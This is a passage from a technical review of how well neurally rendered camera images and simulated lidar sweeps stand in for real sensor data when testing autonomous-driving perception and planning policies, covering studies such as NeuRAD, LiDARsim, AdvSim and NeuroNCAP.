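A fourth model, MapTRv2, draws lane dividers, road edges and pedestrian crossings from camera images. Its mAP fell from 64.5 to 54.0 on the usual data split, where many test streets also appear in the training set, and from 26.6 to 23.2 on a split with separate streets. These relative losses of 16% and 13% are smaller than any of the detectors', probably because NeuRAD reproduces the static street better than moving vehicles.

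### Training a detector to tolerate rendered images

Most work on the gap tries to improve the renderer. Lindström and colleagues instead continued the training of each detector for a few more passes over the data, in three different ways:

- They degraded real images with random noise, blur, colour changes and reduced resolution. This needs no renderer.
- They replaced some real images with NeuRAD renderings. They reconstructed 110 training scenes, which gave 26,478 rendered images, 15.7% of the training set.
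- They trained an image-to-image network on pairs of real and rendered images, so that it learned to add NeuRAD's typical artifacts to any real image. They could then convert all 750 training scenes without reconstructing them.

The labels stay the same in every case because the objects haven't moved. Each cell below gives the mAP on real images, the mAP on rendered images and the detection agreement.

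| Further training | FCOS3D | PETR | BEVFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 / 13.5 / 46.3 | 38.6 / 20.2 / 55.4 | 38.4 / 29.1 / 76.6 |
| Degraded images | 32.5 / 13.5 / 46.5 | 34.0 / 20.4 / 57.6 | 38.9 / 31.0 / 77.6 |
| Rendered images | 31.2 / 23.5 / 58.7 | 35.1 / 29.3 / 70.7 | 38.5 / 31.7 / 78.9 |
| Converted images | 32.5 / 24.5 / 57.3 | 31.4 / 26.1 / 67.9 | 37.5 / 33.0 / 80.7 |

Training with ordinary noise and blur helped little, so tolerance of general image damage does not transfer well to NeuRAD's artifacts. Training on rendered or converted images substantially raised the scores of FCOS3D and PETR on rendered images, but neither method closed the gap with real images. On real images, FCOS3D and BEVFormer lost about a point at most, while PETR lost seven points, nearly a fifth of its score, when trained with converted images.

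Training a policy to tolerate rendered images changes the model under test. If a company then ships the original version instead of the adapted one, a pass in simulation is weak evidence of how the shipped policy will drive. Lindström also warns that the effect depends on the combination of renderer and model, so the company has to measure it again whenever either one changes.

### Moving and turning the camera

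In closed-loop tests the ego vehicle leaves the recorded path, so Lindström and colleagues rendered views from 1 m and 2 m to either side. They could use only 14 of the 111 scenes, because in the others the shifted camera might have ended up inside a building or another vehicle. They used the detector versions that had tolerated rendering best, which were those trained on converted images. There were no real images from the shifted positions, so they compared the detections with those from the real, unshifted images, after correcting for the known shift.

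BEVFormer's agreement was 77.4 at the recorded position, 68.3 when shifted 1 m away and 59.5 at 2 m. At 2 m, PETR's had fallen from 71.3 to 53.8 and FCOS3D's from 61.6 to 39.7. These drops reflect both worse rendering away from the recorded path and real changes in the view, since one car may hide another from the new position or the ego vehicle may straddle a lane line. The detections would therefore have differed even if the rendering had been perfect.

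An experiment with rotation comes closer to separating the two. The researchers turned the whole set of cameras on the spot by angles from 5° to 180° and ran MapTRv2 on the renderings. Turning on the spot hardly moves the cameras, and other cameras had already recorded the directions they now faced, so the renderings should be nearly as good as before. The researchers noticed no deterioration. On the data split with separate streets, a version of the model that had already trained on unrotated renderings still fell from an mAP of 24.6 without rotation to 17.3 at 15°, 11.4 at 30° and 5.2 at 90°.

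Adding rotated renderings of the training scenes to the training set raised the score at 90° from 5.2 to 17.3 and at 30° from 11.4 to 18.4. The extra training recovered 12.1 of the 19.4 points lost between 0° and 90°, or about 60%. On the usual split of the data, the share was also about 60% (28.8 of 49.2 points). The test images were the same as before, so their quality cannot explain the recovered points. Most of the original loss at 90° must have come from something that training could fix. The most likely cause is that MapTRv2's original training data included almost no roads viewed from that angle, because cars rarely stand across a lane.

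One objection is that the model may have learned to cope with artifacts peculiar to rotated renderings. Both versions had seen ordinary NeuRAD artifacts in training, which weakens this objection but does not rule it out. The extra training also raised the score on real, unrotated images from 26.9 to 27.5. Tolerance of artifacts would not explain this gain, though 0.6 points is too little to rely on. Lindström and colleagues find it hard to say how much of the loss comes from the images and how much from the unfamiliar situation.

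The distinction matters for tests where the ego vehicle swerves. In one example with the camera shifted 2 m to the left, the edge of the road should have run underneath the ego vehicle, but MapTRv2 still drew it to one side, as in normal driving. If MapTRv2 learned to do this from ordinary driving, it would make the same mistake on a real road, and a resulting crash would show a real fault.

### Predicting the gap from image quality

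Developers of renderers usually report image-quality scores, which are far easier to compute than the results of running a driving policy on thousands of images. The oldest is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), 10·log₁₀(255²/*E*), where *E* is the mean squared difference between corresponding pixels on a 0–255 scale. NeuRAD reached 26.5 dB on the nuScenes validation scenes, which corresponds to a typical difference of 12 brightness levels per pixel. Another common score, SSIM, compares brightness, contrast and structure in small patches.

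Two newer measures use a neural network trained to recognize images. LPIPS feeds both images of a pair through the network and measures how much its internal responses differ. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two whole sets of images. It describes the network's responses to each set by a mean *μ* and a covariance matrix *Σ*, and computes

FID = |*μ*₁ − *μ*₂|² + Tr(*Σ*₁ + *Σ*₂ − 2(*Σ*₁*Σ*₂)^½).

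Tr is the sum of the diagonal elements. For both measures, a lower value means the images are more alike. FID doesn't need a real counterpart for each rendered image, so unlike the other three measures, it works for shifted views.

Lindström and colleagues computed these measures for each scene and correlated them with BEVFormer's detection agreement. For the unmodified detector, the correlation was 0.49 for PSNR, 0.50 for SSIM, −0.66 for LPIPS and −0.67 for FID. LPIPS and FID predict agreement better, but FID accounts for only about 45% of the variation between scenes (0.67²), so a good FID can't guarantee a small gap in a particular scene.

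Lindström's thesis gives an example of how pixel differences can mislead. A NeuRAD rendering with a PSNR of 28.5 dB blurred a pedestrian, and the detector missed the person. Shifting all the colours of the real image gave a worse PSNR, 24.6 dB, but the detector still found everything it had found before. The blur affected only a few pixels, but the detector needed them to find the pedestrian. An adversarial test similarly depends on one vehicle, the attacker, and an average over the whole image may barely change when that vehicle is badly rendered.

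Lindström suggests measuring how FID relates to agreement where real images exist, then using that relation to decide how far the camera may move from the recorded path. FID rose from 52 at the recorded position to 77 at 1 m away and 96 at 2 m. But FID also reacts to unusual content. When the cameras were turned by 90°, it more than doubled, from 54 to 127, although the renderings looked about as good as before. The reference images contain few roads seen side-on, so even perfect renderings would have scored badly. FID therefore probably overstates the rendering error in the unusual positions that adversarial tests produce.

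### Whole policies

Detection scores do not measure how a plan changes. A policy may keep its plan when a car that is driving away is missing, or react strongly to a small change in a nearby car. In *FlowSim*, Wu, Marcos-Ramiro and colleagues (2026) ran UniAD on 3,858 frames from all 150 nuScenes validation scenes, once with real images and once with renderings from SplatAD, a Gaussian-splatting successor to NeuRAD. They then measured the distance between the two complete plans, without judging which was better.

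UniAD carries information over from earlier images, so it was tested in two ways. When only the current images were rendered and the earlier ones were real, its plans differed from those based on real images by 0.31 m on average over three seconds. When the earlier images were rendered too, the average difference rose to 0.61 m, and the difference at the end of the three seconds was 1.19 m. The larger figures are the relevant ones for closed-loop tests, in which the policy's memory soon contains only renderings.

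They also tested TransFuser, a planner that uses sensor data from a single moment, on 6,332 frames from the NAVSIM test set. Its plans from OmniRe renderings differed from its plans from real data by 0.61 m on average over four seconds and by 1.60 m at the end.

How much a 1.19 m difference matters depends on its direction. A car 1.9 m wide has 0.8 m to spare on each side of a 3.5 m lane, so a sideways difference of 1.19 m would take it across the line. A lengthwise difference at 10 m/s means arriving 0.12 seconds earlier or later. The average distance doesn't distinguish the two cases, and a few frames with very large differences among many with almost none could produce the same average.

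*Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* reports a more favourable result using a different measure, the distance between each plan and the human driver's path. UniAD, VAD and LTF, a camera-only version of TransFuser, had very similar average errors on real nuScenes images and on renderings from HUGSIM, the Gaussian-splatting simulator of Zhou and colleagues. But a plan 1 m to the left of the human path has the same error as one 1 m to the right, though the two plans are 2 m apart. Similar errors are therefore compatible with the differences of about half a metre that Wu and colleagues found. Li and colleagues also measured distance from the human path, and found that UniAD's error on renderings depended on which of four simulators produced them. Ljungbergh and colleagues also studied the gap between real and rendered images for NeuroNCAP.

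In the policy-adaptation experiments, UniAD's error grew much larger in closed loop than in open loop. The paper attributes the growth to small early errors that take the ego vehicle into unfamiliar situations. But the renderings also get worse as the vehicle leaves the recorded path, and the comparison cannot separate the two causes. Training data later generated with the same simulator excluded every drive that strayed too far from the recorded path, to avoid artifacts. The evidence that the renderings are faithful therefore covers only driving near that path.

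Wu and colleagues propose to avoid the gap by not rendering. Their network predicts the internal features the policy would compute from real images, using the features of an earlier frame and a list of the actors' new positions. The rest of the policy then plans from these features. For TransFuser, this reduced the average difference between plans from 0.61 m to 0.38 m for a half-second step. For UniAD, with real earlier images in memory, SplatAD's renderings remained closer to the real result (0.31 m against 0.53 m).

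The method has a serious drawback for adversarial tests, because the part of the policy that interprets images never runs on the new scene. The prediction network has learned from recorded traffic what that part normally produces. If the policy would fail to recognize a car standing across the lane, the network may well still output the features of a recognized car. Wu and colleagues tried only one altered scene, in which a car drives on instead of stopping at a red light, and they had no real data to compare it with.

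### Training policies on rendered drives

Rendered images can also supply training data that real driving lacks. Lindström mentions that Bojarski and others, in an early end-to-end driving project, warped recorded images to imitate a car that had drifted out of its lane, so that the network would learn to steer back. He also cites UC-NeRF, in which a depth-estimation model trained on rendered views produced sharper and more accurate depth on real images. But shifting the camera can reveal or hide objects, so labels copied from the recorded view may be wrong.

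The policy-adaptation paper turned a policy's plans by up to 10°, shortened them and added noise, then simulated the resulting drives in HUGSIM. It used a set of rules to pick the best drives and trained a small network on them to correct the original policy's plans. A second network was trained to estimate how well each corrected plan would turn out and to choose among them. In ten safety-critical scenes with added attacking vehicles, these changes raised the share of the route that UniAD completed from 11% to 95%, and its overall driving score from 4.5 to 70.4 out of 100.

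The collision figures improved much less. UniAD's no-collision score in these scenes went from 76.2 to 76.8, and LTF's fell from 80.9 to 72.0. The comparison is rough because the score is an average over time steps and the original policies often failed early. A bigger concern is that the adapted policies were tested in the same simulator that had produced their training data. The ten attack scenes and 70 of the ordinary test scenes were new, but the image style was not. Part of the gain could come from adapting to HUGSIM's artifacts, as FCOS3D and PETR adapted to NeuRAD's. Only a test on real images could rule this out.

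Training does not require realistic images. *RAP* (2025) draws simplified scenes from annotated shapes, with no realistic textures or lighting, and aligns the policy's internal features for these drawings with those for real images. It reports first place on four driving benchmarks, including NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, and argues that shapes and motion matter for driving and textures don't. This holds for training, where the alignment step compensates for the difference in appearance and tests on real images can check the result. In a simulated test, a finished policy receives the rendered images directly and must respond as it would to real ones, so a renderer that produces useful training data may still be unsuitable for testing.

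### The missing measurement

A paired test needs a real image, and none exists for an adversarial trajectory, so an engineer can measure only three of the four combinations of real or rendered images with recorded or altered situations. The failure rates below are invented. A failure means that the policy's plan at a single moment would end in a collision if the ego vehicle followed it, so the engineer can also count failures on the real log without running the policy in a closed loop.

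| Invented example | Recorded situation | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Real images | 3% | cannot be measured |
| Rendered images | 5% | 60% |

Economists and epidemiologists estimate missing values of this kind with difference-in-differences, which here assumes that the renderer adds the same number of points to the failure rate on the log and in the attack. On the log, the renderer raises the rate from 3% to 5%. If it also adds 2 points in the attack, the rate on real images would be 60 − 2 = 58%, and nearly all the simulated failures would be due to the policy rather than the renderer. If the renderer instead adds 20 points in the edited views, the real rate is 40%. Even without extra artifacts in those views, the estimate depends on whether the renderer adds to the failure rate or multiplies it. Multiplying by 5/3 also raises the rate from 3% to 5% on the log, but implies a real rate of 36%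 in the attack.

The shifted views partly test the constancy assumption. For the 14 scenes, the table compares each model's mAP on real images from the recorded position with its mAP on renderings from that position and from 2 m to the side. The last column shows the result in the invented example if the renderer's 2 points grew by the same factor.

| Model | Gap at recorded position | Gap at 2 m | Growth | Implied real failure rate |
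|---|---|---|---|---|
| PETR | 8.0 | 13.3 | 1.7 times | 57% |
| FCOS3D | 7.6 | 14.4 | 1.9 times | 56% |
| BEVFormer | 3.3 | 8.7 | 2.6 times | 55% |
| MapTRv2, separate streets | 1.2 | 7.7 | 6 times | 47% |
| MapTRv2, usual division | 1.4 | 21.0 | 15 times | 30% |

The gap grows for every model, so these results don't support the assumption that it is constant. Accounting for the growth would barely change the conclusion for the detectors but would halve the estimated failure rate for the mapping model. These factors probably overstate the renderer's effect, because part of the loss at 2 m comes from the unfamiliar position and would occur with real images too. The rotation experiment suggests that this part is large for MapTRv2. Subtracting it would hide a real weakness of the policy. Collisions also don't increase at a fixed rate as detection scores fall, so the last column illustrates only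 how sensitive the estimate is.

The renderer could also lower the failure rate in the attack, for example if a smear around the attacking car makes the policy brake early. The rate on real images would then be above 60%, and a tester who subtracted the renderer's effect measured on the log would correct in the wrong direction.

A tester may only need to know whether the real failure rate is above 10%. It would be 10% or lower only if the renderer accounted for at least 50 of the 60 points. That is at least 25 times the renderer's effect on the log, which is more than the largest growth in the table. But Lindström and colleagues moved only the camera and left all the vehicles where they were, so their data give no factor for an attacking car that has been turned to expose a side that isn't visible in the log.

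## Lidar: edited sweeps and attacks on lidar-based policies

A lidar supplies its own light, so moving a car in a recording does not leave it with the wrong sunlight, as it can in a camera image. Editing a lidar recording is still hard because the sensor takes time to scan its surroundings, point density depends on distance, and some pulses never return.

### What a sweep records and what an edit changes

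The spinning lidars on most test vehicles send out short pulses of infrared light. If the echo of a pulse arrives after a time Δ*t*, the surface that reflected it is *c*Δ*t*/2 away, where *c* is the speed of light. This distance and the direction of the pulse give one point in space. The sensor also records the echo's strength, called intensity. A sweep is the set of points from one full turn, which takes about a tenth of a second. A 64-laser sensor records about 110,000 points per sweep.

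Software often stores a sweep as a range image, a grid with one row per laser and one column per horizontal direction. Each cell holds the distance to the surface in that direction, or is empty if no echo arrived.

When a car takes a new path, the cells that now point at it need new distances. Copying the car's recorded points to the new place does not work because the number of points depends on the car's distance from the sensor. With 2,048 columns, neighbouring pulses are 12 cm apart at 40 m and 3 cm apart at 10 m, so a car 1.8 m wide fills about 15 columns at 40 m and 59 at 10 m. The number of rows increases in the same proportion, so a car moved from 40 m to 10 m needs about 16 times as many points. A simulator therefore needs a model of the car's surface that it can sample again at the new position.

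The car also casts a lidar shadow, an area behind it that no pulse reaches. A car 1.8 m wide and 10 m ahead hides a strip 5.4 m wide at 30 m. If the simulator left the old points there, pulses would seem to pass through the car. The log also has no points behind the car's old position, because the car blocked the view. The simulator has to fill this hole with road, walls and parked cars from another source.

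### LiDARsim: stored surfaces and missing returns

In *LiDARsim*, Manivasagam, Wang and colleagues (2020) took the missing surfaces from other drives. They recorded each place three times on average, aligned the sweeps to within centimetres and removed everything that moved. They kept one point per 4 cm cube and turned each of these points into a small disc (a surfel), oriented to match the neighbouring points. Each surfel also stores the intensity the lidar measured there, and the distance and angle of the measurement.

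Vehicles come from a bank of more than 25,000 that the researchers rebuilt in the same way. For each vehicle, they collected the points inside its bounding box over a 25-second recording and mirrored them from left to right. To recreate a recorded scene, the simulator picks a bank vehicle with similar dimensions and a similar viewing angle, which may not be the car in the log. The method handles only rigid objects.

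For each pulse in a sweep, the simulator casts a straight ray from the sensor and takes the nearest disc on that ray. During the sweep, the sensor moves with the ego vehicle, and the simulator updates the other vehicles' positions 360 times.

Ray casting gives a point whenever a line meets a surface, but the real sensor returned about 10% fewer points. Manivasagam, Bârsan and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Zero Domain Gap*, explain the missing ones with the lidar range equation,

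*P*ᵣ = *P*ₜ*D*²*ησ* / (4π*R*⁴*β*²).

Here *P*ᵣ is the received power, *P*ₜ the emitted power, *D* the diameter of the receiver, *η* the losses in the air and the sensor, *σ* the target's cross section, *R* its distance and *β* the beam width. Doubling the distance to a target smaller than the beam divides the power by 16. For a wall, it divides the power by only four because the beam covers four times the area. The sensor misses echoes that are too weak to stand out from background light. Dark paint and surfaces that the pulse hits at a shallow angle can therefore leave gaps in a car's point cloud.

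LiDARsim trains a neural network to predict these gaps. The network takes the simulated range image, along with each disc's stored properties, and estimates the probability of an echo for each cell. Real sweeps of the same scenes serve as training labels. The simulator then randomly keeps or drops each cell's echo according to its probability.

To measure the benefit, the researchers trained vehicle detectors on 100,000 simulated sweeps and tested them on real ones. When the simulated sweeps had no missing returns, the mAP was 69.2. Removing a random 10% of points raised it to only 69.4, while the network raised it to 71.6, so it matters which points are missing. Training on real data gave 75.2. Replacing the bank vehicles with 140 computer-designed models reduced the score from 71.6 to 65.9, a bigger drop than from not simulating missing returns. These figures are for training on simulated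 data, and the order of importance could differ when testing a finished policy.

### Lidar from neural fields and Gaussians

UniSim and NeuRAD use neural fields to render lidar as well as camera images. For each lidar pulse, the renderer calculates a weighted average of distances along the ray, as it does for a pixel's depth: *r* = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*d*ᵢ, where *w*ᵢ is the weight of the point at distance *d*ᵢ. It calculates intensity the same way.

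Averaging the distances along a ray causes errors at the edges of objects. If half a ray's weight falls on the edge of a car at 12 m and half on a wall at 30 m, the simulated point lands in empty space at 21 m. Kang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Instant LiDAR*, detect such points by computing Σᵢ *w*ᵢ(*d*ᵢ − *r*)², which measures how widely the distances along a ray are spread. In the example, both distances are 9 m from the average, so their filter would delete the point.

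Gaussian methods for lidar store lidar properties in each blob instead of colour. *URL-Sim* (Qian, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives each blob an intensity and two numbers, *b*_drop and *b*_hit, which determine the probability of no return, e^*b*_drop / (e^*b*_drop + e^*b*_hit). These three values vary with the viewing direction. When a vehicle is moved, its blobs shift and rotate by the same formulas as in camera rendering. A small network then corrects the finished sweep.

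Qian and colleagues add models for road users that change shape. For pedestrians, they use a jointed body model, as in OmniRe, and take the starting poses from the camera images because lidar points on a person are too sparse. For cyclists, a network learns how the blobs move over time. Time is one of the network's inputs, so a cyclist on a new path will probably pedal as in the log, even at a different speed.

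Both kinds of renderer must also account for movement during the sweep. In a sweep lasting a tenth of a second, an oncoming car at 20 m/s covers 2 m. At a distance of 30 m, the laser passes over the car's front in about a millisecond, so its shape hardly changes, but its recorded position can be up to 2 m from where the car is when the sweep ends, depending on when the laser reaches it. A car alongside may take up a quarter of the laser's rotation, and a relative speed of 20 m/s then makes it appear about half a metre too long or too short. A tester who gives an actor a new speed has to recompute these distortions.

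### AdvSim: attacks on four lidar-based systems

In *AdvSim*, Wang, Pun and colleagues (2021) used LiDARsim to attack complete driving systems. They searched each of 5,000 drives in North American cities for the six seconds in which other vehicles most restricted the ego vehicle, which gave 3,953 scenarios for training and 409 for testing.

The attacker is normally the vehicle closest to the ego vehicle. It follows the kinematic bicycle model, and the search varies its acceleration and how quickly its path bends. The search can also change the attacker's starting point by up to 5 m in each direction, its starting speed by up to 5 m/s and its heading by up to 45°. Acceleration and braking stay within 2 m/s², and sideways acceleration within 3 m/s². The program samples 200,000 paths and discards any that leave the road, hit another actor or hit the ego vehicle on its recorded path. It then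 replaces each path the search generates with the most similar one that remains.

Under these limits the attacker can't brake hard, so the scenarios leave out many real emergencies. The rule about the recorded path removes crashes that no driver could have avoided, since the ego vehicle could always stay safe by driving as the human did. But a policy may be unable to tell from the first second of data that the human's path is the safe one.

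For each candidate path, AdvSim edits the recorded sweeps in three steps:

1. It deletes the points inside the attacker's old bounding box.
2. It fills the empty cells of the range image with distances from LiDARsim's background model.
3. It ray-casts a vehicle from the bank at the new position and keeps the smaller distance in each cell.

If a cell holds a wall point at 24 m and the attacker is now 12 m away in that direction, the cell changes to 12 m and the wall point is removed because the attacker blocks it. If another car was already at 8 m, the cell stays at 8 m. All other points still come from the real sensor, so much less of the input is simulated than in a rendered camera image. But the background model contains no moving objects. If a bus hid a pedestrian in the log, moving the bus won't reveal the pedestrian unless the simulator also adds the person.

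The driving system received one second of edited sweeps and a map, and returned a plan for the next five seconds. The program then moved the ego vehicle along this plan and the attacker along its own path, and checked for a collision. The tests were open loop, because the system received no further sweeps and the lidar stayed at its recorded positions.

The search maximised the sum of three terms: the distance between the plan and the human driver's path, a collision penalty, and a penalty for breaking traffic rules and uncomfortable driving. Most experiments used only the first two. Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier scores to choose the next candidate, tried 75 paths per scenario. Each path was also a chance to find simulated points that happened to confuse the network.

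All four systems use lidar and a map. IL predicts the ego vehicle's future positions directly. NMP learns a cost for each possible position and picks a low-cost path. PLT detects vehicles and predicts their motion before a separate planner weighs safety costs. P3 predicts which areas other road users will occupy. The table gives results for the original scenarios and the attacks.

| System | Collision within 3 s | Collision within 5 s | Distance from human path at 5 s |
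|---|---|---|---|
| IL | 5.7% → 8.9% | 20.4% → 25.2% | 8.7 → 10.8 m |
| NMP | 2.6% → 14.2% | 14.5% → 42.2% | 9.3 → 13.2 m |
| PLT | 1.3% → 5.5% | 12.1% → 31.6% | 5.1 → 7.3 m |
| P3 | 0.8% → 3.9% | 8.5% → 32.0% | 4.7 → 6.6 m |

On average, the five-second collision rate rose from 13.9% to 32.8%. The paper describes this as an increase of over 200%, but the rates it reports give an increase of 136%.

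These percentages measure how often a fixed plan collides, not how often a vehicle would crash. The systems' plans collided in 8.5–20.4% of the original scenarios, where the lidar data were real and the human driver had hit nobody. Between 65% and 88% of the collisions in the attacks happened after the third second, and a vehicle that replans several times a second would have had new sweeps long before then. Suppose the attacker drives 20 m ahead of the ego vehicle at the same speed and starts braking at 2 m/s² just after the last sweep. If the ego vehicle's plan is to keep a constant speed, the gap shrinks by 25 m in five seconds and the plan ends in a collision, but in closed loop the policy could slow down.

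The collisions within three seconds are better evidence of a fault, but the simulated lidar could still have caused some of them. Vehicle detection got worse in the attacks, with average precision falling from 81.7 to 72.7 for NMP and from 83.5 to 75.2 for PLT. The attacker may have been harder to detect in its new position, or the systems may have reacted to the simulated points. A useful control would be to replace the attacker with a simulated copy on its recorded path. Any rise in the collision rate would then be due to the simulator. Wang, Pun and colleagues compared the attacks only with the original scenarios.

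They did test whether an attack on one system also worked on another. P3 collided in 32.0% of the scenarios found by attacking P3, but in only 14.0% of those found by attacking NMP, 13.1% of those for PLT and 6.8% of those for IL. The attacks therefore mostly exploit something specific to each system, which could be a weakness in its driving or an unusual sensitivity to LiDARsim's points.

Training P3 on attacks reduced its collision rate in the test attacks from 32.0% to 17.7%. Training it further on difficult real scenarios instead, with no simulated lidar, reduced the rate to 21.1%, a reduction more than three quarters as large. The rest of the improvement may have come partly from P3 adapting to simulated points.

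### How closely real and simulated sweeps agree

The LiDARsim paper contains some of the evidence that AdvSim lacks. Manivasagam, Wang and colleagues took a detector trained only on real data and tested it on real sweeps and simulated copies of them. They counted a detection as correct if its box overlapped the labelled box enough, measured by intersection over union. With a threshold of 0.5, average precision was 91.5 on real data and 90.2 on simulated data. With the stricter threshold of 0.7, it was higher on simulated data (77.9) than on real data (75.2).

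The detector's results still differed between the two versions more often than these scores suggest. At the 0.7 threshold, it detected 13.5% of the labelled vehicles in only one version. This count excludes false detections, which can make a policy brake unnecessarily.

Manivasagam, Bârsan and colleagues later asked which simulator errors cause such differences. They recorded twenty 20-second drives on a Californian highway with three lidars, rebuilt each scene with surfels and simulated the same sweeps. They then ran a complete detection, prediction and planning system in open loop on both the real and simulated sweeps, and compared all detections, including false ones, and the positions planned for five seconds ahead.

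They also used the real sweeps to correct the simulated ones, one type of error at a time. In the table, an agreement of 1 and a plan difference of 0 would mean identical outputs.

| Simulated lidar | Detection agreement | Plan difference |
|---|---|---|
| Other vehicles frozen during each sweep | 0.49 | 4.62 |
| Standard simulation, with moving vehicles | 0.77 | 3.22 |
| Points without a real counterpart removed | 0.75 | 3.30 |
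| Real multiple echoes added | 0.79 | 2.71 |
| Wrong distances corrected | 0.88 | 1.80 |
| Distances corrected and extra points removed | 0.93 | 0.92 |

Ignoring the vehicles' motion during a sweep was the worst mistake. The ego vehicle's motion mattered little, probably because the system received sweeps already corrected for it. Ignoring the vehicles' motion should matter less in slow city traffic than in these highway drives.

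Wrong distances came next. They arise when the stored shape of a vehicle is inaccurate or when a real pulse goes through a window and the simulated one does not. Removing the points that the real sensor did not return is the best that a network like LiDARsim's could achieve, but it helped only after the distances were right. Before that, it made both scores slightly worse. Multiple echoes, which occur when part of a pulse bounces off one surface and the rest off another, made up about 5% of the points but clearly affected the plans.

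Adding both multiple echoes and stray real points reduced the plan difference from 3.22 to 2.50. The usual detection score did not reflect this improvement, as the gap in average precision increased from 0.047 to 0.056.

An adversarial test can't use most of these corrections because nobody has a real sweep of the attack. A tester can still model motion during the sweep, use the sensor's exact laser angles (a small gain in agreement, from 0.73 to 0.77) and check the attacker's shape. A tester can also check point density. *A Lightweight Method for Validating Simulated LiDAR Configurations Based on Point Density* (2026) compares how the number of points on an object falls with distance in real and simulated data, but doesn't claim to predict a policy's behaviour.

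The gap remains with newer renderers. Kang and colleagues ran a fixed detector on six recordings from the Waymo dataset and on reconstructions of them by five methods, including NVIDIA's NuRec and their own Instant LiDAR. The geometric error in the table is the average distance from each simulated point to the nearest real one, plus the same average from real to simulated points. The detection scores for the recorded path come from 24 sweeps not used in the reconstructions. For the last column, the researchers moved the sensor 3 m to the left.

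| Sweeps | Geometric error | Vehicle AP, recorded path | Vehicle AP, 3 m to the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | – | 0.671 | no real data |
| NuRec | 0.141 m | 0.445 | 0.247 |
| LiDAR-GS | 0.176 m | 0.439 | 0.341 |
| SplatAD | 0.216 m | 0.438 | 0.258 |
| LiDAR-EVS | 0.222 m | 0.419 | 0.357 |
| Instant LiDAR | 0.276 m | 0.524 | 0.434 |

NuRec had the smallest geometric error and Instant LiDAR the largest, yet Instant LiDAR gave the best detection. Geometric accuracy is therefore an unreliable guide to how a lidar detector will behave, just as PSNR is for a camera detector. Results were worse for pedestrians than for vehicles, with pedestrian average precision falling from 0.591 on real sweeps to 0.154–0.336 on the reconstructions.

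These losses are much larger than those in the LiDARsim paper, but the two studies used different data, detectors and scoring rules, so the difference is not evidence that simulators have got worse. LiDARsim also had several drives through each place and a large bank of complete vehicles, while the newer methods rebuilt each scene from a single short recording. Kang and colleagues used very few sweeps and one detector, and their own method performed best.

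### When the simulated camera and lidar disagree

Many policies fuse camera images with lidar, for example using lidar to measure distance and images to recognise objects. An edit must then change the data from both sensors consistently. AdvSim changes only the lidar, so if a fusion policy received the edited sweeps with the original images, the attacker would appear in a different place in each.

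Smaller disagreements between camera and lidar are more likely in practice. If the vehicle model in the lidar sweep is 30 cm to one side of the one in the camera image, about a sixth of a car's width, it is 30 pixels off at 10 m for a focal length of 1,000 pixels. Some of the lidar points then fall on the background in the image. A fusion policy may treat the attacker as two objects, lower its confidence in the detection or rely on the wrong sensor. Testing with only lidar or only camera would not reveal this, because each sensor's data could look correct by itself.

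Simulators differ in how they keep camera and lidar data consistent. *RealEngine* (Jiang, Song and colleagues, 2025) fits separate background models to the images and the lidar data, and inserts vehicles as 3D meshes. The recorded positions in its dataset were too coarse, so it first aligns the sweeps with one another. The two background models can still put a kerb or wall in slightly different places. *IDSplat* (2025) fits one set of blobs to the data from both sensors. Its training penalises errors in colour, distance, intensity and missing returns, as well as any blob that blocks a pulse short of where the real pulse hit something.

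When a single model generates both camera and lidar data, the two sensors agree on the car's position even when it is wrong. The shared model can also hide disagreements that would occur on the road. A black car may be obvious in an image but return few lidar points, and a policy that handles this badly will pass the test if the simulator gives the car too many points. The sensors also record at different times. If a car approaches at 15 m/s and the camera takes its image 50 ms before the laser reaches the car, its positions in the real camera and lidar data differ by 75 cm, and the simulator should reproduce that offset.

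On the recorded drive, a tester can find out which sensor is responsible for a change in the plan by simulating only the camera, then only the lidar, then both. If the plan changes only when both are simulated, errors in the two are probably combining. If it changes when just one is simulated, that sensor's simulated data may be faulty, or it may not match the other sensor's real data.

### Closed-loop tests with lidar

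There is little closed-loop evidence for lidar. Manivasagam, Wang and colleagues tested an improved version of NMP in 110 simulated scenarios in which a car hidden by a bus turns into the ego vehicle's lane. They varied the ego vehicle's starting speed and the moment the car appeared. The planner avoided a crash in 90% of the scenarios and crashed in roughly 11. The researchers had no real sweeps of these events and did not separate planning errors from simulator errors.

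Researchers have studied cameras much more than lidar. NeuroNCAP and HUGSIM supply much of the closed-loop evidence on rebuilt drives, but Jiang and colleagues note in their comparison of simulators that neither produces lidar. UniSim and RealEngine both produce it. In RealEngine tests, inserted vehicles can change lanes suddenly or block a junction, and the policy replans from new images and lidar sweeps after each step. *Lao Siji* (2026) compares driving policies on three closed-loop simulators built from real scenes, and each rival policy received the camera views it was trained on. *UnsDrive* (2026) runs a closed loop with synchronised camera and lidar data, but in virtual mines, so it offers no evidence about rebuilt road drives.

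Measuring the gap is also harder in closed loop. Manivasagam, Bârsan and colleagues limited their comparison to open loop because the other road users had to behave identically in both versions. As with images, there is no real sweep to compare against once the ego vehicle leaves the recorded path. The closest substitute so far is Kang and colleagues' 3 m shift, about the distance of an evasive lane change. NuRec's vehicle score was 0.569 on the sweeps used for the reconstruction, 0.445 on the unused sweeps between them and 0.247 after the shift. As with the shifted cameras, part of the last drop may come from the changed view rather than the rendering. But if a lidar-based policy swerves and then hits a second car, it may be because that car was hard to detect in the simulated sweeps.

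## Scripted collision tests in closed loop

NeuroNCAP (Ljungbergh et al., 2024) tests camera-based policies in closed loop, so a policy can change its plan as a collision approaches. The benchmark is modelled on Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety. In Euro NCAP's collision-avoidance tests, the car crashes unless it brakes or steers by itself, and it earns partial points if it hits the obstacle at a lower speed.

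### Twenty collisions from fourteen drives

Ljungbergh and colleagues selected 14 of the 150 validation drives in nuScenes and rebuilt them with a large version of NeuRAD. They deleted every moving road user from each scene and then put one vehicle back as the target, the actor on a collision course with the ego vehicle. They chose targets that the cameras had recorded from close enough and from the necessary angles, and used mirroring to fill in hidden sides. They left out pedestrians because NeuRAD renders only rigid objects. In *Neural Rendering for Safety-critical Autonomous Driving Simulation*, a shorter account of the same work, they count 20 scenarios of three types:

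- In the ten stationary scenarios, the target stands in the ego vehicle's lane, often at an angle. The ego vehicle can brake or steer around it.
- In the five frontal scenarios, an oncoming target has drifted into the ego vehicle's lane. Braking only softens the impact, so the ego vehicle has to steer.
- In the five side scenarios, the target crosses from a perpendicular direction. The ego vehicle can brake, or steer slightly and speed past.

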